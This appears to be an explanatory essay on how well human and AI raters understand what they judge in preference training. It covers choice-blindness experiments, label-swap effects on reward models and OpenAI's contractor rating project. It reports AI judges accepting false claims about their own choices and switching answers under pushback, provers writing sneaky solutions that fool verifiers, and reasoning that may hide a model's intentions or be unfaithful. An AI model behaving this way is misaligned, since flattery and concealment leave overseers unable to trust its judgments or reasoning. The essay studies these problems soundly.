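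A different test measures whether another model can use the reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models increasingly long excerpts from the start of a stronger model's chain of thought and had them finish the problem each time. The stronger model's main score, called first-order transfer utility, is the weak models' average accuracy over all excerpt lengths. If a weak model fails when given the first quarter or half of a chain of thought but succeeds when given three quarters or all of it, that chain of thought scores 50%.

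They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models on mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission puzzles. More accurate models tended to have slightly lower transfer scores, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate at 81% but ranked 11th for transfer. The claim in the paper's abstract that the best-performing models rank lowest is too strong, because Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth for accuracy and third for transfer.

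A weak model could do well by copying an answer that appears early in the text. Roytburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the ranking from excerpts that didn't yet contain the answer, and it stayed largely the same. This makes the test more informative than a readability rating, because the weak model has to use the text. But this test too used only problems that the stronger models had solved, and text that helps a reader reach a right answer might lead the same reader to a wrong one just as effectively.

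### Why a model is a weak substitute for a human reader

Kirchner and colleagues first saw improvements with a small verifier and then confirmed them with people, but other results in their paper suggest that such improvements don't always carry over to people. In one variant, they removed the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, as in ordinary preference training. Over several rounds, the verifiers generally became harder to fool, but people judged the solutions no better. This is weak evidence because it comes from the same flawed pilot as the result on sneaky solutions.

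Strong models also read solutions differently from people. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on math solutions with right answers but bad reasoning, such as shuffled steps, a missing step or a circular argument. GPT-5 recognized only 51.6% of them as flawed, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, recognized 83.4%, even though all nine could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves.

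This ability seems to interfere with grading. The models often worked out the answer first, saw that it matched, and then overlooked or excused the faulty reasoning. One solution used invented principles to assert that a collection contained 20 trucks, without deriving the number. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain.

The researchers also tested 195 people, who recognized 74.5% of the flawed solutions and solved 80.8% of the problems. The people worked only on the easier problems, while the models' totals included harder ones on which the models did worse, so the totals don't show who grades better on the same problems. The results do show that a model's skill at solving problems poorly predicts its skill at judging reasoning, which was less true of people.

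This is a particular concern for the coverage score, because the models did poorly on missing steps. A capable model may fill a gap without noticing it, while a reader who lacks the knowledge gets stuck. The people in Sun and colleagues' study were also close to chance on missing steps, so having people assign the scores wouldn't necessarily be better. A human study can measure directly how often readers miss a gap, whereas a model's score is a prediction that still has to be tested on people.

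### Reasoning that did not produce the answer

Even complete and readable reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't accurately reflect the process that produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues argue that nobody can currently measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning.

They have a partial answer for hard problems. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, the text must contain some of the reasoning it needed. On an easy question, the model may find the answer without the text, which could then be a justification added afterwards.

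How much this matters to a rater depends on the task. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid regardless of how its author found it, so Kirchner and colleagues treat legibility as separate from an account of the model's thinking. When a model recommends one of three bank accounts and cites its low fees, a rater can check the fees. But if the model actually chose the account because it was listed first, the explanation is no evidence that the model considered the other two.

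Raters outside the company that built a model may not see its original reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5 and other proprietary models because their developers provide only summaries of the models' reasoning.

Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model to make its original reasoning more readable could make it less accurate and encourage it to hide its intentions. Using a separate translator avoids putting this pressure on the solver, but the translator writes its readable proof as a new text after the solver has answered. Readers can use that proof to check a calculation, but not to find out why a model did something.

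### Easy to follow or easy to believe

The main doubt about all this work is that text that is easy to follow may also be easy to believe. Park and colleagues inserted flaws into a model's moral reasoning and found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who reported more trust also noticed fewer errors. A developer who asked such readers whether the reasoning was clear could mistake their agreement with the verdict for an understanding of the reasoning.

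The best reply is to measure legibility by the errors people catch, not by how easy they find the text. Kirchner and colleagues did this in their main test, and their definition of soundness requires it. The following invented figures show how far the two measures can diverge for two styles of explanation:

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who find it easy to follow | 90% | 60% |
| Right solutions approved | 95% | 80% |
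| Wrong solutions approved | 60% | 20% |
| Correct verdicts if half the solutions are right | 67.5% | 80% |

Readers prefer style A but judge solutions written in style B more accurately. The test has to include correct solutions as well as incorrect ones, because otherwise a style so obscure that people reject everything would score best.

A correct verdict can be a lucky guess, so it helps to have readers identify the error. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes a study in which people had to support their verdicts on two answers with evidence and point out specific mistakes. The researchers tried fixed templates for these critiques but dropped them because annotators found them inflexible.

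A single score for errors caught can also hide the kinds that people nearly always miss. Park's and Sun's participants both had the most trouble with missing steps. Critiques may be especially useful for these, since Saunders and colleagues found that their model's help increased comments about coverage, the content that a summary should have included, more than any other kind. But an event missing from a summary may be easier to notice than a step missing from an argument.

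## Raters who justified choices they had not made (2026)

To find out whether raters understood an output, a developer can ask them to explain their choices in writing. Wen and colleagues read such explanations to work out how wrong answers had won approval, and Stiennon and colleagues relied on them when labelers seemed to have made a mistake. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested what these explanations reveal by secretly replacing the response a rater had chosen with the one they had rejected. Most raters did not object, and some praised the response they had just turned down.

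### The experiment with faces

The method comes from *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005). They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

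Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned only afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. Participants with unlimited time noticed more often, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

They also compared the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices, and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some reasons could only be about the swapped photograph, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had picked a blonde woman. Others could only be about the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

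*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented choice blindness as a way to continue the work of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgments. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. That result shows that many people in the group gave a wrong reason but doesn't identify them, whereas a swap can show that a particular person did.

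### The experiment with AI responses

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and had each of them compare 20 pairs of AI responses. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of choices by Anthropic's early raters. After ten of the comparisons, Wu asked for a justification on a new page that showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". In four of those ten cases, the response shown was the one the participant had rejected. The page didn't show the other response or whether this one had been A or B.

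Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 trials, or 9%. All 18 reports came from 11 of the 50 participants. Wu's margin of error puts the true rate between about 6% and 14%, but the real uncertainty is larger because each participant's four trials are not independent.

Wu then sorted the justifications by which response they described.

| What the justification described | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
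| The swapped response on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| The response the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |

In one case, the user asked why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose an answer saying that Venus shines in the morning sky and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object at night after the moon. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, citing the claim about brightness. That claim is true of Venus, but the answer never mentions Venus or explains the planet's connection to the Devil.

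Only the 42 justifications based on the swapped response clearly show people giving reasons for a choice they had not made. The 69 that described the original response may well give the real reasons. The page asking participants to explain a choice appeared less than a second after they made it, so many may have typed what they remembered without rereading the text. The 91% figure therefore measures how often people failed to report a swap, while the rate of clearly invented reasons was 21%.

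The 21% is approximate because language models sorted the justifications. Wu checked the results by hand, but another set of models audited the justifications credited to the swapped response and changed 13 labels.

### What a written reason can show

When raters did not report a swap, their justifications were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. A company therefore couldn't identify the invented ones by length or writing time. More generally, a fluent justification does not show that the stated reason guided the choice. A rater may pick the longer answer out of habit and then, when asked why, look through it for a good point to mention.

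A rater's stated reason can still be useful evidence about the output, even if it did not cause the rater's choice. If a rater rejects an answer and writes that it recommends twice the dose on the package leaflet, a pharmacist can check that claim.

A justification also has to be specific to be worth checking. More than a third of Wu's justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", would fit almost any response. A developer could find these by showing a second person the justification and both responses, but not the rater's choice, and asking which response the justification supports. If the second person picked the response the rater chose, that would show that the rater had read it closely enough to describe it, though not that the description was correct.

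Replacing the raters with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu asked 15 language models to choose a response and explain why, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33% of cases. When the models had given a choice without reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the false claim, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The models also switched under open disagreement. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but told it that the other response was much better, the median model switched 91% of the time.

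### Noticing a swap without reporting it

Some participants may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this by showing 41 people pairs of color photographs and swapping eight of their 30 choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps during the experiment. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. Participants identified more than 80% of the swaps they had not reported, and on average wrongly picked fewer than one unswapped pair each.

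Knowing about the trick may have helped participants work out which choices had been swapped. But the researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and found that they were wider after swaps than after ordinary choices, even when the participant said nothing.

Ten participants reported no swaps during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture they were shown. Most of those who reported only some swaps said they hadn't reported the others because they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

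Petter Johansson, who led the original study, told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the face experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up as the explanation for its results. Wu's results suggest that some of the participants who never reported a swap, but perhaps not most, had noticed one and stayed silent. Nine of these 39 participants described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end, while the other 30 gave no sign of having noticed it.

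Wu argues that silent awareness makes no practical difference, because a company records the label and not what the rater noticed. That is true if the only concern is whether raters would catch a wrong label, but the difference matters a great deal for judging their understanding. A rater who notices the wrong response, assumes they misclicked and politely defends it may have understood both responses perfectly well, and needs a button for reporting errors.

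### Trust, similar responses and memory

Wu's page also gave participants good reason to trust it by telling them which response they had chosen, and it removed the A and B labels they could have used to check. Such cues can matter more than the content. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action. Professional rating tools often keep both responses on screen, and Wu acknowledges that this could change how often raters notice a swap.

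Many of the pairs may also have been too similar for participants to care which one they had picked. Wu required only a modest difference in wording between the two responses. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, barely above chance, which suggests weak preferences, poor labels or both. Someone who finds two explanations of photosynthesis equally good can understand both and still not notice a swap. But people in the face experiment missed swaps between faces that looked quite different, so similarity can't fully explain the missed swaps. Grassi and colleagues found no clear effect of similarity in their experiment with photographs, but people reported more swaps when they had been confident in their choice.

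Another possibility is that a rater understands a response, chooses it for a good reason and then remembers only the gist, which the other response may share. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* states its conclusion in its title, and the 69 justifications that described the original response show that people often remembered at least part of what they had read.

A swap therefore tests whether people keep track of their choices, not whether they understood the text. To separate the two, a developer could ask raters how the two responses differ before asking which one they chose. A rater who explains the difference correctly has understood the responses, even if they misremember their choice, while one who can't describe the difference may never have understood it.

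The sample was also small and came from a single website. Wu points out that developers often use workers like these, but trained specialists may behave differently.

### Training on swapped labels

In ordinary preference training, the software records the response each rater clicked and nobody swaps it, so a rater who would miss a swap can still supply a correct label. Wu's 91% is therefore not an error rate for preference data.

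But software does sometimes record the wrong preference. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-supplied preferences. People found the bug by inspecting the data months after its release, and correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples.

To measure the effect of such errors, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of them. Wu measured the reward signal as the margin, the average amount by which the chosen response in a test pair outscores the rejected one. According to a curve fitted to the results, swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 32.6% halved it for a model with 2 billion.

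Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model's quality, hardly changed. It is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains the difference. If a share p of raters prefers the better response, and the software swaps a share s of the labels at random, the better response wins in

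p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

of the recorded choices. The table shows what an ideal reward model with unlimited data would learn from a strong preference and a weak one.

| Labels swapped | Strong preference: recorded wins | Score gap | Weak preference: recorded wins | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

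Each swapped label shrinks the gap between the two scores, but the better response keeps the higher score until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so in this ideal case it wouldn't fall before that point. With limited data, random errors reverse the smaller gaps more easily, so accuracy falls slowly.

A smaller gap can be harmless. If every score shrinks by half, a developer can optimize twice as hard and get the same trained model. Changes in the ranking cause the damage, and accuracy may not reveal those either. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because many of these changes agreed with the test labels. Some of the changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

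Wu also used the corrupted reward models to select the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the selections with the model trained on the original labels. Selection helped less as more labels were swapped, and didn't help at all at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The corrupted models' own scores for the selected responses still rose when there were more responses to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight. A developer who looked only at those scores would think selection was improving the responses.

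Wu estimates that 10 to 15% of the dataset's original labels were already wrong, based on a 63% agreement rate between Anthropic's researchers and raters. But if the two groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, that rate would mean each was wrong about a quarter of the time.

### Why errors on close pairs may do more damage

In another test, Wu swapped 30% of the labels but concentrated the swaps on either the closest pairs or the clearest ones. Concentrating them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal. The smaller model then ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the original model, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. When the swaps were concentrated on the clearest pairs, it ranked only 23% differently.

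Wu says that close pairs contribute a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns, but does not explain why. One possibility is that clear differences appear in many pairs, so correct labels can outweigh the mistakes. For example, thousands of pairs show that raters dislike rudeness. A subtle difference, such as whether an answer mentions an important exception, may decide only a few close pairs, and if all of those are labeled wrongly, there are no correct labels to offset them.

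Based on the training formula alone, swapped labels should at first be more disruptive on clear pairs than on close ones, the opposite of Wu's result. When a reward model already gives the chosen response a 90% chance of winning, a correct label changes its scores very little, and a swapped label changes them nine times as much. For a close pair, the two labels have effects of about the same size. Wu's result is therefore worth repeating on other datasets.

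Wu's evidence that close pairs are where choice blindness occurs comes from the AI judges, which accepted false claims more often when their preference was weak. Human raters probably make more errors on close pairs for other reasons, since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were less likely to repeat slight preferences than strong ones.

### Ratings without a preference behind them

A rater's choice may be unstable because the rater had no real preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply a finding from opinion research to preference training. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. They had no opinion but gave answers anyway, which researchers call non-attitudes.

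Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a range from non-attitudes, which contain no information about what people value, to genuine preferences, which contain the most. They looked for examples in PRISM, where people sometimes scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which a person's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and they sorted these cases by hand.

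| Type | What the score reflects | Example of one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 | 4 |
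| Genuine preference | A real but unsettled view | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 | 1 |

Everyone understands a greeting, so the large differences in those scores have nothing to do with comprehension. But a person who gave the repeated question 47 probably hadn't read it properly. The researchers selected only inconsistent scores, so the table doesn't show how common each type is. Their categories also involve judgment. PRISM's users compare several models' replies, so how good the same greeting looks may depend on the replies beside it.

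Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for unstable ratings. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the responses, or compare a rater's scores on different items that involve the same value. None of these checks detects a consistent misunderstanding, such as a rater always taking "helpful" to mean "informative".

The rewording check can reveal a lack of knowledge as well as an unstable preference. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, two requests asked in different technical terms how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference, but the person may not have understood that the second request was dangerous. About 24% of raters scored these two requests more than 30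 points apart, compared with 5% for two harmless questions about executives' education.

### The harm verdicts that changed

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect the overall result. They repeatedly drew five raters from PluriHarms and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The paper reports that removing the less consistent half of the raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. An appendix instead lists 17 reversals when only the more consistent raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent ones did. The 18.6% may combine the two, in which case removing the less consistent raters reversed the verdict for fewer than 18.6% of the requests.

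The more consistent raters scored requests 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent ones. The abstract wrongly presents this difference as the effect of filtering out the less consistent raters. If the two groups are equally large, filtering raises the average by only about half as much.

A more serious problem is how this part of the study measures inconsistency. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of requests, and it doesn't use repeated items. If two topics each contain one mild request and one dangerous request, a rater who gives 90 to both self-harm requests and 20 to both privacy requests has an inconsistency ratio of 0. A rater who gives 10 to the mild requests and 90 to the dangerous ones has a ratio of 1.5, despite paying more attention to what each request asks for.

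Filtering by this measure could therefore remove some of the most careful raters. There are no gold labels to check whether the verdicts became more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company couldn't avoid inconsistent raters by hiring people with a particular background.

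### Asking for reasons before the choice

Wu's experiment does not show whether requiring written reasons improves preference data. Participants wrote their justifications after choosing, too late to affect the choice. They also did so for only half of the pairs, and Wu did not compare them with a group that wrote none. Their agreement with the existing labels was low, which does not suggest a benefit, but this is weak evidence because those labels contain many errors.

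Wu recommends that raters state their criteria before they choose. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, much as Coyne does. Either method could make raters consider something they would otherwise skip, but it could also lead them to favor whatever is easiest to put into words.

A developer could test this by randomly assigning raters to write reasons before choosing, after choosing or not at all, and comparing their choices with gold labels. The developer could also ask raters for something a reader can check, such as the sentence that decided their choice, or a restatement of what the user wanted, written before they see any response.

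## Raters who must first restate the request: OpenAI's Project Lily (2026)

OpenAI already asks some of its raters for this kind of restatement. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what they believe the user wants, and then judge possible replies.

The summary can show that a rater misread the request, but not whether the rater understood the replies. If a chatbot wrote the summary, it is no evidence of what the rater understood. The following week, Cox reported that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors for using AI to do their work.

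### From the prompt to a score

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The dashboard hides the username but may show a summary of the user's past requests to ChatGPT and where they live. The contractor summarizes the request, then rates and critiques several ChatGPT responses to it.

Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* reports that the summary is one sentence long and that the contractor compares four responses. The contractor must note at least three points that match or depart from the behavior OpenAI expects, then score each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). A rater can therefore record that all four responses are bad, which would not be possible by simply choosing between them. If OpenAI converts the scores into wins and losses for training, as Anthropic's researchers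 did with their early eight-point scale, that information is lost.

According to one of the leaked guides, an excellent response should "understand the user's intent, provide helpful and accurate assistance" and have a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. Contractors also check for flattery, too many emojis, stock AI phrases and claims to human experience. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports, for example, that ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but not that it likes to do something "as a chef".

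Although the guide mentions accuracy, Tom's Hardware reports that contractors don't grade it beyond flagging obvious mistakes. According to Punto Informatico, they pay closer attention to medical, legal and financial responses that lack sources. A layperson can notice a missing source more easily than a wrong dose. The scores therefore mostly reflect how well a response fits the request and how it sounds. Tom's Hardware says other teams probably check the facts.

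Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and real prompts, so the account of the procedure is based on documents. Information about working conditions comes mainly from one anonymous contractor. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, this person earned more than $50 an hour and complained that the guidelines changed often and sometimes contradicted each other. If that is right, a rater could understand the request and every response and still give unreliable scores because the standard was unclear.

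OpenAI in effect confirmed that contractors read conversations when it told 404 Media that it first runs them through Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information. The company acknowledged that some details can get through. It did not answer when 404 Media asked where it had told users that people might read their chats, but pointed to a help page after publication, as Constantin (2026) also notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. Tom's Hardware found that the notice was at least two years old. So OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but a person who works with the prompts doubted that users knew about it, and some users had asked ChatGPT not to share their conversations.

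### What the summary can catch

Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and adds only "Too long?" One rater writes that the user wants to know whether the letter is too long, and will probably prefer a response that gives an opinion. Another writes that the user wants a shorter version, and will probably prefer a response that rewrites the letter. The scores alone would show a developer only that the raters disagreed. With the summaries, the developer can see that they interpreted the request differently, and can settle the disagreement with a clearer instruction.

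The order of the steps also helps, because a rater who has already written down what the user wants can't as easily pick a favorite response and then decide that the user must have wanted it. Wu's participants wrote only after choosing.

The rater's summary of the request is a weak check when the prompt is short and explicit. If the user asks for the capital of Australia, a rater can copy the question almost word for word without thinking. The summary is more informative for a long conversation where the user changes their mind halfway through. Even then, somebody has to compare it with the prompt to catch a misreading.

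OpenAI's privacy filter can also make requests harder for raters to understand, because it sometimes removes too much. If a tenant in Leeds asks about her deposit and the filter deletes the city's name, a rater could accurately summarize what remains and still mark down a response for assuming that English law applies.

### Teach-back in medicine

Doctors and nurses use a similar technique called teach-back. *The Use of Teach Back at Hospital Discharge to Support Self-Management* describes it as a cycle in which the patient repeats the information in their own words, the professional clarifies whatever the patient got wrong, and the patient tries again until both have the same understanding.

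Some evidence suggests that this works better than giving people more to read or watch. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a meta-analysis of ways to improve consent before operations, including leaflets, videos and digital media. Interactive methods appeared to work best, particularly those with feedback or teach-back. But the review found few studies of teach-back in surgery, and many clinicians don't use it. In a 2021 survey of internal medicine residents, only 17% said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

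Research on consent to medical studies has focused on methods other than summaries like Lily's. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (2013) reviewed 54 interventions from randomized trials. Twenty-two were improved consent forms and sixteen used multimedia, but only three were tests or feedback, the category closest to Lily's summary.

Better presentation had mixed results. In one trial from that review, a touch-screen presentation replaced a brochure for cancer patients, and their average score for understanding rose from 17% to 34%. The more recent *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (2026) found that videos made no clear difference. With text alone, 87.3% of participants got at least five of seven questions right, compared with 83.9% to 87.2% of those who also saw one of three videos. These participants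 did well from the start, so the videos had less room to improve their scores.

Asking people whether they understood is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Broad consent in the emergency department*, 95.1% of patients said they generally understood what they had signed. But when the researchers asked which parts they had agreed to, 9.8 to 16.4% of answers, depending on the part, differed from the nurse's record.

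In teach-back, a patient restates what they were told and the professional corrects any misunderstanding. Project Lily has raters restate the request, but it may not have anyone check their summaries. Without that check, a contractor who misreads a request will rate all four responses by the wrong standard. A developer could check for such mistakes by showing each rater a second person's summary of the same request after they have written their own. If the two differ, the rater would reread the prompt before scoring anything.

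An accurate restatement doesn't show that a rater can draw inferences from the request. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025) tested participants with eleven factual questions and one that required an inference. They answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly, but only about 35% of participants got the inferential question right, whether they had received the information on video or in writing. That one question may have been badly worded, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a good check should test what follows from a text as well as what it contains.

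### A question about the response

For example, suppose a user wants a Python function that averages a list of daily temperatures and skips missing readings, marked as None. A rater summarizes this request perfectly. One of the responses keeps a reading only if Python treats it as true. Python treats both None and 0 as false, so the function also skips every day on which the temperature was exactly zero.

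The developer could give the rater the list 0, 10, None and ask two questions:

1. What should the function return?
2. What does this function return?

The first answer is 5, the average of 0 and 10. The second is 10, because the code drops the zero. A rater who answers 5 to both has understood the request but missed the bug.

The check depends on the input. Given 10, 20 and None, correct and faulty programs both return 15, so a rater who missed the problem would still pass. The developer doesn't need to know in advance that the code is wrong, because running it on a range of unusual inputs automatically answers the second question.

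For ordinary prose, the developer could ask raters which claim the response depends on. If a response tells a tenant that she can stay because her landlord gave too little notice, that conclusion depends on how much notice the law requires. A rater who names that claim has followed the argument, even if she can't say whether the claim is true. A specialist could then check that claim instead of the whole response.

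If these questions took two minutes per response, they would add eight minutes to a task with four responses, or nearly $7 at $50 an hour. A developer could save money by asking only about the highest-scoring response, where an unnoticed mistake would do the most harm.

### Contractors who let a chatbot do the work

Cox's (2026) follow-up, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, draws on more internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors who worked on various OpenAI projects, not necessarily Lily. All three said that the rules prohibited using AI, and two said that people had been dismissed for it. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

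Mercor, a company that hires contractors for this work and employed two of the three, told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. There is therefore good evidence that contractors were dismissed, but not of how many. One document cites more than ten thousand contractors for some OpenAI projects, and one worker said that "tons" had been caught "in a group of thousands", which is too vague to calculate a rate from.

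A leaked document sets out rules for contractors who review the work of others. They may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation, or AI detectors, which are unreliable. They have to judge whether a rater used AI from the overall pattern, including repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes and work that is finished very quickly. They must not tell raters why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

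These signs may wrongly implicate an honest rater who works quickly and uses dashes, and may miss a rater who rewords a chatbot's summary and waits a few minutes before submitting it. Keeping the reasons secret makes cheating harder, but also makes it harder for an innocent rater to answer an accusation.

The best-known estimates of AI use among crowd workers are old. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarize research abstracts. They estimated from the workers' keystrokes and the style of their text that 33 to 46% had used a language model. A second study by Veselovsky and colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the rate at about 30% on a similar task. The rate fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and made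 them harder to use, for example by disabling copying and pasting. The rate among Lily's raters could be higher or lower. They also write summaries, but they earn more and risk losing their jobs, and chatbots have improved a great deal since 2023.

A comprehension check works because people who haven't read the prompt usually fail it. Suppose 80% of raters read the prompt properly, and 95% of those write a correct summary. The other 20% skim it, and only one in ten of them writes a correct summary. About 97% of correct summaries then come from raters who read the prompt properly. If half of the skimmers use a chatbot that summarizes correctly 95% of the time, this share drops to 88%. If all of them do, it drops to 80%, the same as with no check.

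Raters could also use a chatbot to answer the questions about the response, since it can easily work out what a short function returns. A live conversation in which a rater explains a few recent scores would be harder to fake. Companies already use video for hiring. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes interviews in which an AI avatar assesses applicants' answers and manner of speaking.

### Raters who choose the worst response

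Cox also spoke to a contractor who had trained models for several AI companies. The contractor said they either gave "zero attention to the results" and chose at random, or deliberately chose the worst output. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too, but told 404 Media it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse" (as quoted more fully in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*). This is one anonymous person's account, and nothing connects it to Lily.

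A rater has to understand the responses to reliably avoid the best one, so a saboteur could write a perfect summary, predict what the code does and then give the wrong score. Comprehension checks can't detect this, but hidden gold items can. On 20 choices between a right and a wrong answer, someone who guesses gets about 10 right. A saboteur who can identify the right answer 80% of the time, and always picks the one they think is wrong, gets only about 4 right.

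Sabotage also does more harm than guessing. If every rater is honest and right 80% of the time, the better response wins 80% of comparisons. If one rater in ten guesses instead, it wins 77%, and if one in ten picks the response they think is worse, it wins 74%. The contractor was probably right that one person among hundreds changes little on common requests. On a subject that few raters see, one person's scores could matter much more.

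Working conditions may explain some of this behavior. A freelancer on a project for an unnamed AI lab told Bianet that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that workers received no pay for tasks that ran over. On these terms, a rater who reads everything carefully can earn less than one who guesses or asks a chatbot. The contractor with the termination letter told Cox they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work.

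### The ban and supervised help

OpenAI has good reasons to want ratings made without AI. Getting a chatbot's opinion directly is far cheaper than paying someone $50 an hour to pass it on. If raters secretly use chatbots, those opinions enter the data as human judgments, and a chatbot with the same faults as ChatGPT may approve of those faults. A contractor who pastes a user's conversation into an outside chatbot also sends private information to another company.

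But the reviewers' rules prohibit some uses of AI that don't necessarily replace a reviewer's judgment. Someone who understands a response may want Grammarly or a translation tool to help explain what is wrong with it. AI can also help people judge, as the assistant's quotations helped DeepMind's less experienced fact-checkers.

A developer that supervises raters' use of AI can choose what the AI shows them and measure how often it misleads them. Nobody has tested the verdict a rater gets by secretly asking a chatbot which response is best. A developer could therefore ban AI for the summary, which is meant to test the rater, but provide an approved tool that finds evidence about the claims in a response. Lily's raters would have little use for such a tool unless OpenAI also asked them to check for more than obvious mistakes.
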